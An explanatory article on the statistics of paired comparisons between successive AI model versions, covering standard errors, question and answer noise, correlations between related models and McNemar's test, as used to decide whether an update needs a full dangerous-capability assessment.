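# Paired comparisons between successive AI model versions to detect capability jumps

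## What a comparison of two model versions is meant to decide

In a paired comparison, two AI models answer the same questions, and the analyst examines the difference between their scores on each question as well as their average scores. The method is standard in statistics, and researchers have recently urged its use on large language models. One use is in safety testing. Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and each time they must decide whether the safety assessment of an earlier version still holds.

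Repeating the whole assessment is slow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations of the most serious risks. A developer can instead run quicker automated tests on the new version, compare the results with those of the version it has already assessed, and start the long evaluations only if the gap is large enough.

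In August 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether to run a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, which it had fully assessed that May. Its policy at the time required a new full assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that Opus 4.1 fell short of that standard, and voluntarily ran a set of automated tests. A developer that runs a full assessment unnecessarily wastes some weeks of specialists' time, while one that wrongly skips it releases a more dangerous model based on tests of a weaker one.

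### Versions, checkpoints and scores

An *item* is one question or task that the evaluators score separately, such as a multiple-choice question about virology or a piece of software to break into. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the model's *score* is the share of items it gets right.

A *model version* is one release, or one candidate for release, in a developer's line of models. Developers also save a model's state at points during training, and evaluators can test such a *checkpoint* just like a finished version. The checkpoint they test may not be the one the public gets. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of the model to test its refusals, while most of the published results come from the final checkpoint. Two checkpoints of one model can differ a good deal. The UK government's AI Security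 Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The *reference model* is the earlier model with which a developer compares the new version. It need not be the direct predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 was an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 also compares it with the company's stronger Opus and Mythos models, and concludes that it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

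*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation per answer. The same version can score much higher at one level of elicitation than at another, so a score applies only to the level used in the test. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

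### Three questions that one test can raise

A comparison of two model versions may be meant to decide whether the new version is better at all, whether it is better by more than a stated margin, or whether it has crossed a capability threshold. These questions need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because the same test results may be relevant to all three.

To decide whether the new version is better at all, the analyst looks only at the difference between the two scores and asks whether chance could explain a gap of that size between equally capable models. The answer is of little use for safety, because nearly every new version is better at something, and a test with enough items will detect gains too small to matter.

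This question is useful because it includes a margin, and a difference in scores can answer it too if the developer has fixed the margin beforehand and can express it in points on the test. Under the European Commission's code, for instance, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an assessed reference model, and so be exempt from some duties, if several conditions hold. One is that the new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. But a small and noisy test will seldom detect a difference of any size, and a developer could mistake the lack of a detected difference for evidence that the new model is no more capable. The code addresses this risk in general terms by requiring developers to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error.

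A comparison alone can't show whether a new version has crossed a capability threshold, because the threshold is a fixed level and the comparison measures only the difference between versions. A two-point improvement may be enough to cross the threshold if the older version was just below it, while a twenty-point improvement may still leave the new version far short. When the difference is small, though, an earlier judgement about the older version can support the same judgement about the new one. Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning in September 2026 when it judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that the model lacked the capabilities at Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

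An inference of this kind is no more reliable than the earlier judgement it rests on, and it gets weaker as the reference model nears the threshold. Anthropic had written that placing the earlier Mythos 5 below the same threshold was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer that always compares a new version with the one just before it can also miss a large cumulative change. Five updates of two points each will pass as five minor changes, even though the last version is ten points above the model that the specialists examined. Comparing with the last fully assessed model, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did, avoids that mistake.

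Absolute scores are hard to interpret, although relying on them throughout would be simpler. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a score on a given test usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. A test writer who picks harder items lowers every score without changing any model. Absolute estimates can also be very imprecise. The non-profit evaluator METR expresses capability as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under 2 hours to more than 20.

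Testers also need different elicitation for each question. To measure the difference between two versions, they want identical conditions for both, even if those conditions hold both back. On one set of cyber tasks, for example, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task so that results stay comparable over time, and accepts that the limit understates what the models can do. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, testers want to find the most that a determined misuser could get out of it. A result from the capped test is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold, even if it is useful for comparing two versions.

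### The chance error in one score

Suppose a test has 500 items. The old version gets 300 of them right, or 60%, and the new version gets 320 right, or 64%. Is the new version better?

Miller treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items that nobody will ever see in full. What the developer wants to know is how the version would do on the whole pool; what it has is a score on 500. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in that score. For items marked right or wrong it is

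√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share right and n the number of items. For the old version that is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or 0.022, which makes 2.2 percentage points. The new version's standard error is nearly the same.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the version's true score. The interval is 55.7% to 64.3% for the old version and 59.8% to 68.2% for the new one.

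These figures assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, and the correct value was three times what the simple formula gives. Standard errors can be wrong for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

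### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

The two intervals in the example overlap between 59.8% and 64.3%, but this does not rule out a difference between the versions. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for ecologists, lists inferring no difference from overlapping intervals among standard misreadings.

Part of the trouble is that judging by overlap overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two scores. For the true scores to be equal, somewhere in the region of overlap, the old version must have been unlucky and the new one lucky in the same test, and large errors in opposite directions seldom coincide. When two scores are independent and have equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference is therefore only about 1.4 times that of one score, but judging by overlap in effect treats it as double.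 By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In the example, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so a gap of about 6 points is significant, but the intervals do not separate until the gap reaches about 8.5. A new version that scored 67% would therefore be significantly better even though its interval overlapped the old one's. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule of thumb that, for independent scores, two 95% intervals can overlap by about half the margin of error of one score before the difference stops being significant.

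In charts of AI results, many developers draw error bars that extend one standard error to each side, making them about half as wide as a 95% interval. They often leave these bars unlabelled, as Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such short bars can lead readers to make the opposite mistake. At 65%, the new version's bar would not overlap the old version's, although the five-point gap would still be smaller than the six points needed.

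Large jumps show up under any of these readings. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. On a 500-item test, a 19-point gap would be clear however the error bars were calculated. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 68.6%, was within the margin of error.

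Both versions answered the same 500 items, so their scores are not independent. If they were, the four-point gain in the example would not be statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +10 points, so the developer could truthfully report finding no significant difference, even though its data would also be compatible with a nine-point gain.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses exam scores to explain what he calls data noise, or *question noise*, which is the chance variation that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. If one pupil scored 60% on last year's exam and another scored 50% on this year's, the first may be the better pupil, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, easy questions would have helped them both, and the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that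 the first pupil is better.

Even when both versions take the same test, another kind of luck remains. A pupil who half knows an answer may get it right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Language models vary in the same way, because they normally pick their words partly at random. *Answer noise* (Wang's prediction noise) is this chance variation in a model's answers to the same item. Testers can measure it by giving the model an item as many times as their budget allows, because the model can start afresh at every attempt. A teacher can hardly do this with a pupil, who remembers the earlier exam. The simple standard error of 2.2 points includes both kinds of noise and does not show how much is due to each.

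Giving both models the same questions does not eliminate question noise either. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model is right on a random 50 and another on a random 52. Neither model ever changes its answers, so there is no answer noise, but the result does not show that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Sharing the questions helps to the extent that the same ones are hard for both models. The tester can ignore question noise only when the particular questions are all that matters, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Question noise matters in tests of dangerous capabilities because the questions stand in for the many tasks that a misuser might attempt.

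The example must therefore also specify which items each version got right. The new version may have solved all 300 items that the old one solved and 20 others, or it may have gained 120 items and lost 100. Both cases give 60% and 64%, with the same standard errors and the same overlapping intervals. Items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong are called *discordant items*. In the first case there are 20, all favoring the new version, which is hard to attribute to luck. In the second there are 220, split 120 to 100, and chance might produce a surplus of about that size. A paired comparison can distinguish the two cases because it uses the results on each item, whereas an *unpaired comparison* uses only the two averages and their separate errors.

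Outsiders can often make only an unpaired comparison from published results. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of a set of requests that broke the company's rules, and Opus 4 to 97.27% (± 0.43%). Readers can't work out from these figures how many requests Opus 4.1 handled better than Opus 4 and how many it handled worse.

A dispute over METR's time horizons concerned whether models can be compared when their individual estimates have wide confidence intervals. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that the intervals were too wide for METR's test to separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-4, which was released fifteen months earlier and was, according to the post, obviously less capable. A reply from METR's side agreed that the intervals were large but attributed most of their width to uncertainty about the set of tasks. Because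 all the models face the same tasks, it argued, the differences between them would generally still be significant. METR's January 2026 note is more cautious. According to the note, the error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those on single estimates because the models' results are correlated, but they are still too wide to distinguish a model 10% above the previous best from one 20% above it.

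## How using the same questions for both versions cancels noise

A paired comparison starts from the difference between the two versions' scores on each item. On a test with right and wrong answers, that difference is +1 if only the new version gets the item right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both get it right or both get it wrong. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two average scores, so pairing does not change the estimated gain, which is four points either way in the 500-item example. Pairing does change the standard error, and Miller derives this change by splitting each score into two parts.

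### Difficulty and luck in a single score

Call the new version A and the old version B. For each item, Miller writes a version's score as

s = x + ε.

Here x is the *item mean*, the average score the version would get if it answered the item a very large number of times. The answer noise, ε, is the amount by which chance moved this particular score above or below that average. If a version solves an item in 70% of attempts, its item mean is 0.7. On any one attempt it scores either 1, with answer noise of +0.3, or 0, with answer noise of −0.7, and over many attempts the noise averages to zero.

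The *variance* of a set of scores is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard error of the average score is the square root of the variance divided by the number of items. The variance of one version's scores splits into two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average answer-noise variance.

The first part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty and produces question noise. The second part, answer noise, comes from the model's inconsistency in answering the same question. Miller calculates both parts for a test where the model's mean scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The difficulty part is then 1/12 and the answer-noise part 1/6, so answer noise makes up two thirds of the total variance.

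### The part that both versions share

For the difference between the versions, let a be the amount by which A's score on an item exceeds A's average score, and b the same for B. The difference on that item then departs from the average difference by a − b. Its square is a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over the items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The *covariance*, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when both versions tend to do better or worse than usual on the same items. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term, which amounts to assuming the covariance is zero.

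Replacing each score with its two parts turns the covariance into four terms:

Cov(A, B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + Cov(x_A, ε_B) + Cov(ε_A, x_B) + Cov(ε_A, ε_B).

The last three terms are zero. Answer noise averages zero on easy and hard items alike, so it is uncorrelated with the item means. Each version also generates its answers separately, so A's luck on an item does not affect B's. (Testers can deliberately remove this independence by feeding both models the same random numbers, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*.) Only Cov(x_A, x_B) remains. Pairing therefore removes noise to the extent that the same items are hard for both versions, but it does not reduce answer noise.

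If both versions have the same variance V, the result becomes simpler. The *correlation* ρ is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and

Var(A − B) = 2V(1 − ρ).

The unpaired variance is 2V, so pairing reduces it by the fraction ρ. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by less. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by 29%, 0.75 by half, and 0.9 by about two thirds. If the correlation were negative, with one version tending to score low on the questions where the other scored high, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention this possibility in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, but Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models.

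In the 500-item example, the versions scored 60% and 64%, and the unpaired interval for the gain ran from about −2 to +10 points. The paired interval depends on how many items the new version gained and lost on the way to its net gain of 20:

| Items gained | Items lost | Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.9 points | 2.3 to 5.7 |
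| 69 | 49 | 0.50 | 2.2 points | −0.2 to 8.2 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.07 | 3.0 points | −1.8 to 9.8 |

When items are scored right or wrong, the variance of the difference nearly equals the share of discordant items, so McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the two counts on the left. In the middle row, a four-point gain on 500 items narrowly misses significance even with a respectable correlation of 0.5.

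The first row shows the highest correlation possible for these two scores, since the new version solves every item that the old one solved. This maximum falls as the scores move apart. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for it, which yields about 0.41 when one version scores 80% and the other 40%. Pairing is therefore less effective for very large jumps, but a developer can see those without it.

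### Miller's worked example, and a slip in it

Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models. On MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, one scores 65.5% and the other 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. In an unpaired analysis, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 points. The models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the paired standard error is √(0.7² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 0.7 points.

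The 2.5-point gap is significant by both methods, but the unpaired interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 points, and Miller's paired interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8. If a developer had decided beforehand that a gain of up to one point was too small to matter, only the paired analysis could rule out a gain that small.

Miller's other illustration, a theoretical one, contains an arithmetical error. It assumes that each model's item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that there is no answer noise, and that the correlation is again 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12, the unpaired variance of the difference is 1/6, and the covariance is 1/24. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance, as it always does when the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5. Miller's November 2024 paper instead gives 1/9, a reduction of one third. The error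 understates the benefit of pairing and carries over into Miller's example of planning a test, which should call for about 727 items instead of 969.

### How much real models agree

How much pairing helps in practice depends on the correlations between real models, which Wang has measured. He collected millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, then calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on each test, an approach he calls the all-pairs method. Some of the data, such as those for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, contain only one answer per item. For MATH500, a 500-problem mathematics test, he had about 1,000 answers per item from each model, enough to measure question noise and answer noise separately.

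Wang first plots the results as a heatmap. Each row is an item, from the easiest to the hardest, and each column is a model, placed by its overall score. Neighboring columns look alike because models with similar overall scores also do similarly on individual items. The pattern is noisier on SWE-bench Verified, where each model had a single attempt at each task. On MATH500, even weak models occasionally solve most of the problems they usually fail, so many failures on a single attempt are bad luck.

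From the paired errors Wang derives a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per item:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A).

The standard error of the paired difference between two models of similar ability is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.5, the value of ρ at which the earlier formula, 2V(1 − ρ), equals V. For a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the standard error is 4 points. An unpaired comparison would need a gap of about 11 points to reach significance, and a paired one about 8.

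Kotawala's results point to a similar figure. He compared five openly available models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, which gave 40 comparisons. In the median case a paired design needed 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The range was wide, however, from 1.33 to 5.39 times, or correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.81. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula in fact assumes pairing.)

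The rule also lets outsiders roughly estimate the paired error when a developer publishes only average scores. A reader who knows the score and the number of items can calculate SE(A) and use that as the estimate. This works only for tests on which the typical correlation holds.

### Why the correlation comes out near one half

Wang explains the rule by assuming that each item has some probability u that a model will solve it, that two models of equal ability share the same u on every item, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across items, where p is the models' overall score. This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the models solve a fifth of the items less than 10% of the time, another fifth more than 90% of the time, and only about an eighth between 40% and 60% of the time.

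The models answer independently, so on an item that each answers correctly with probability u, the variance of the difference is 2u(1 − u). Averaged over the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, this is p(1 − p), the same as the variance of one model's scores. Under this distribution, half of the variance in a single score comes from item difficulty and half from answer noise. Pairing removes the difficulty half because u is the same for both models. The noise half remains for each model, and together these add up to the variance of one score.

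If item means were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's examples, answer noise would make up two thirds of the variance, so even two models with identical item means would have scores that correlate at only one third. Pairing reduces noise more on tests where most items are ones a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

When Wang grouped models by overall score, the Beta curves matched the actual spread of item means well, and he suggests that the fit would improve with an allowance for items that no model can solve. The assumption that two models share the same probability on every item is less realistic. On MATH500, some question noise survives pairing, although it is usually less than half the answer noise. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, Wang also lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Question noise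 then exceeded answer noise, contrary to the explanation, but the total still followed the rule. The rule therefore has better support than the explanation for now, though Wang writes that more data is needed to see whether the rule continues to hold in such cases.

Wang lists several exceptions. When models do little better than chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, most of their correct answers are lucky guesses, and the noise is close to what an unpaired analysis would give. Two outlying results on SWE-bench Verified came from a system that selected its answers with a fixed filter, while other systems draw a fresh answer from the model. Some Llama models had more question noise than others because their answers varied less than they should have, probably due to faulty settings. All of Wang's tests score answers as right or wrong, and he did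 not adjust for groups of related items.

### Whether versions of one family agree more

Successive versions of a model often share training data and methods, and sometimes one starts from the other's weights. They should therefore fail the same items more often than unrelated models do. If so, pairing would be especially useful to a developer testing an update.

The clearest support comes from Kotawala's analysis of the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. The scores of two successive versions, calme-3.1 and calme-3.2, had a correlation of 0.92 across questions. Two other pairs of neighbors in the calme line reached 0.93 and 0.99, while the six pairs that involved other lines ranged from 0.45 to 0.90, with three below 0.5. Calme-3.1 and calme-3.2 differed by 1.2 points. Without pairing, the standard error of that gap would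 be 0.58 points, making it barely significant. With pairing, the standard error is 0.16 points, less than a seventh of the gap. The calme versions are small modifications of existing models, though, and a major release after months of new training may resemble its predecessor much less.

Wang's measurements also suggest that pairing cancels more of the question noise when the two models are closely related. For different finished models tested on MATH500, the question noise left after pairing was usually under half the answer noise. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the answer noise. The comparison is loose because the tests differ.

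A high correlation could arise just because some questions are hard for every model. To look for a correlation specific to related models, Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and removed the effects of each model's general skill and each question's difficulty. Of the 276 pairs, the two with the strongest remaining correlation were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, both successive releases. But Ali picked these pairs after seeing the data, and the overall pattern they accounted for was only marginally significant.

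*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much larger dataset. Zheng and Yang looked for items that favor one model family over others of equal ability. They divided the models into two groups by who had released them, and the same items tended to favor the same families in both groups. They then rescored the models on the items least affected by family. On four of five tests, between 31% and 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other switched order, compared with 11% to 25% when the same number of items was chosen at random. Close pairs within a family also switched more often than with random items, but by a smaller margin. A narrow lead therefore depends more on which items are in the test when the two models come from different families. The fifth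 test showed no such effect.

Other studies find that models from the same family share errors little or no more than unrelated models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models on 1,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, while the OpenAI pair and the Meta pair each had a correlation of 0.44. The same-company pairs were sibling models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, rather than successive versions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds high correlations between unrelated models, with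 the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlating at 0.74 to 0.82.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models were also more alike, even across companies. This similarity does not reduce the error of a paired comparison, because both models are scored as wrong whichever wrong options they choose.

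Research on correlated errors also tends to treat shared difficulty as a nuisance. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large sets of results and found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models shrank or disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. That weakens the case that models think alike in some deeper way, but shared difficulty still helps pairing because it contributes to the covariance in Miller's formula, whatever its cause. Even unrelated models evidently have plenty of it. The result also depended on which models were in the analysis. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement seemed to vanish, because the analysis counted the models' common weaknesses as question difficulty.

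An update that changes little probably agrees with its predecessor more than an unrelated model would, but a shared family name doesn't guarantee this. A developer has the item-level results for both versions and can calculate the correlation between them directly.

Answer noise also limits how strongly the scores of two similar versions can correlate. If two versions have identical item means, the correlation between their single answers equals the share of a score's variance that comes from item difficulty. Under Wang's Beta model that share is one half, so even two runs of the same model would correlate at only 0.5. Correlations of 0.9 and above, like those on Kotawala's leaderboard, are possible only when models answer with very little randomness. A developer that samples one answer per item from each version should expect something nearer to Wang's rule, unless it averages repeated answers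 to reduce the noise.

### Fixed items and the wider population

All of these calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across a broader population of similar questions. Question noise is a source of error only when estimating generalized accuracy.

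Without a wider population in view, Kotawala writes, the gap between two models is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test. Strictly, this is true only without answer noise. If the versions answer partly at random, the gap on a fixed set still varies from run to run, with a variance of

(answer-noise variance of A + answer-noise variance of B)/n.

Pairing can't reduce this figure, because the question noise that it would cancel is already absent.

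Some safety checks concern a fixed set of items. For example, a developer may want to know whether the new version refuses a list of prompts that got past the old version's safeguards. But most capability tests represent a wider range of tasks. This is true even when a rule refers to test scores, as the European Commission's code does, because the rule's purpose is to establish whether the new model is as safe as the old one outside the test.

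Including question noise in the standard error may make little practical difference when comparing two closely related versions with one answer per item. If the question noise left after pairing is half as large as the answer noise, which is the upper end of what Wang usually found on MATH500, including it increases the standard error by only about 12%. It matters more for a single score, because question noise makes up half of the variance under the Beta model.

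Question noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the same test does not reveal it. Wang gives the example of a training curve, which plots a model's score as training proceeds. Every point on the curve comes from the same questions, so its ups and downs contain no question noise. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one curve stayed above the other throughout. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96.

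The wider population can also differ from the test in its mix of subjects. Kotawala checked the effect of treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as a sample too. One pair of unrelated models differed by 6.6 points, and 433 items would have been enough to detect this gap reliably if all the items were independent. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and correcting for this raised the number to 13,621, more than the whole test contains. For the four pairs with correlations of 0.9 or higher, the correction added at most 37% to the number of items needed. These figures are rough because there are only 14 subjects. They suggest that small updates usually shift scores by similar amounts across subjects, but a developer that had trained a new version heavily in one field, such as biology, could not assume this.

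## Significance tests for questions scored right or wrong

When every item earns either 1 or 0, the results of two versions reduce to four counts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | Both right | Lost |
| Old version wrong | Gained | Both wrong |

Only the discordant items, those gained or lost, contribute to the gap between the scores. If the new version gains G items and loses L on a test of n items, the gap is (G − L)/n.

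Suppose the versions are equally capable. Each discordant item is then as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. Each toss moves the surplus, G − L, up or down by one, so over G + L tosses the surplus has a variance of G + L, and

z = (G − L)/√(G + L)

is the surplus measured in standard errors. (McNemar's own statistic is the square of z.) A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant by the usual convention.

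Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prove that z stays the same if the analyst drops every item on which the versions agree. Suppose that, on a test of 500 items, the newer version gets 50 right that the older one missed and misses 30 that the older one got right. The gap is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Among only the 80 items on which the versions disagree, the gap is 25 points, with a standard error of 11.2. In both cases z, the gap divided by its standard error, is 2.24.

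The number of other items still affects the size of the gain. With the same 50 and 30 on a test of 5,000 items, z would again be 2.24, but the new version would score only 0.4 percentage points higher.

### One score gap, three results

McNemar's test gives these results for the running example, in which the old version solves 300 of 500 items and the new one 320:

| Gained | Lost | Discordant | z | p-value from z | Exact p-value |
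|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 2.24 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 70 | 50 | 120 | 1.83 | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| 128 | 108 | 236 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The *p-value* is the probability that equally capable versions would produce a surplus at least this large in either direction. The four-point gain is significant only with 80 discordant items. The case with 120 is close to what Wang's rule of thumb predicts for two similar models that each answer once. The 236 items in the last row are the number expected if the two versions' results were independent. The new version would then solve 64% of the 200 items that the old one failed (128) and fail 36% of the 300 that the old one solved (108). The z of 1.30 in that row is the same as in an unpaired test.

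The last column comes from the exact form of the test. The analyst uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of G or more heads in G + L tosses of a fair coin, then doubles it to allow for surpluses in the other direction. The two p-values nearly agree when there are hundreds of discordant items, but not when there are only a handful. If a new version gains four items and loses none, z is 2.0, which looks significant, but the exact p-value is 0.125 because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant items, and if there are only six, all must go in the same direction. This is true for a test of any length, so a 5,000-item test with few discordant items also needs the exact form. Software computes it instantly, so there is little reason not to use it every time.

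A developer concerned only about increases in capability can leave out the doubling. This *one-sided* test halves the p-value, so the exact figure in the middle row falls to 0.041, which is significant. The developer has to choose between the two forms before seeing the results, because picking the direction afterwards doubles the false alarm rate from the stated 5% to 10%.

### Why the common methods agree

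Analysts also use the sign test, the paired bootstrap and Miller's paired standard error on such data. Wang shows in an appendix that these methods all give nearly the same result for right-or-wrong scores.

The *sign test* is the coin-tossing argument itself, so the variance of the surplus is G + L. Miller's method instead starts from the difference on each item. The average of the squared differences is (G + L)/n, because each discordant item contributes 1. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance for one item, and multiplying by n gives the variance of the surplus:

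G + L − (G − L)²/n.

The *paired bootstrap* simulates drawing a new test. A computer picks n items at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats and keeping the two versions' results on each item together. It then recalculates the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. Wang derives the variance of the surplus across such resamples and gets the same expression.

The sign test omits the last term because it assumes that the versions are equal, which makes the expected gap zero. The term is tiny unless the gap is large. With 50 items gained and 30 lost, it reduces the variance from 80 to 79.2 and raises z from 2.24 to 2.25. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the score or the way of sampling items is complicated. Unlike McNemar's test, both the bootstrap and the direct formula also work when items can earn partial credit.

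A comparison from November 2026 confirms the agreement on real data. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) compared a small model that chooses among listed options with a version they had tuned to ignore the order of the options. An item counted as a success if the model chose the same option in every order they tried, so the scores measure stability rather than accuracy. On 951 items, tuning fixed 215 and broke 38, a gain of 18.6 points. McNemar's formula gives a z of 11.1. Khan and Logesh's bootstrap interval runs from 15.6 to 21.7 points, and the direct formula gives the same interval to one decimal place. The whole interval lies well above the five-point minimum gain they had set in advance.

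Pairing reduced the standard error only slightly in this case, from 1.65 to 1.56 points, because whether the base model was stable on an item was only weakly related to whether the tuned model was.

### Tests with few items

The standard errors and z-scores above rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova checked how well this works on short tests by simulating evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and counting how often each kind of interval contained the known true score. For a single model with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. On shorter tests, both the usual interval and the bootstrap were far too narrow, including for paired comparisons.

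If two versions agree on all 30 items of a test, the direct formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap does too, since no resample can contain a discordant item. Yet two versions can quite possibly agree on all 30 items even if they disagree on nearly 10% of the wider pool.

Bowyer and his co-authors recommend a Bayesian interval instead. The analyst starts with a broad range of possible true scores for both versions and correlations between them, then gives more weight to the combinations that better explain the observed results. These intervals had roughly the right coverage in the simulations, even on short tests. The simulated data came from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favors the method, but the intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones when the researchers changed that distribution.

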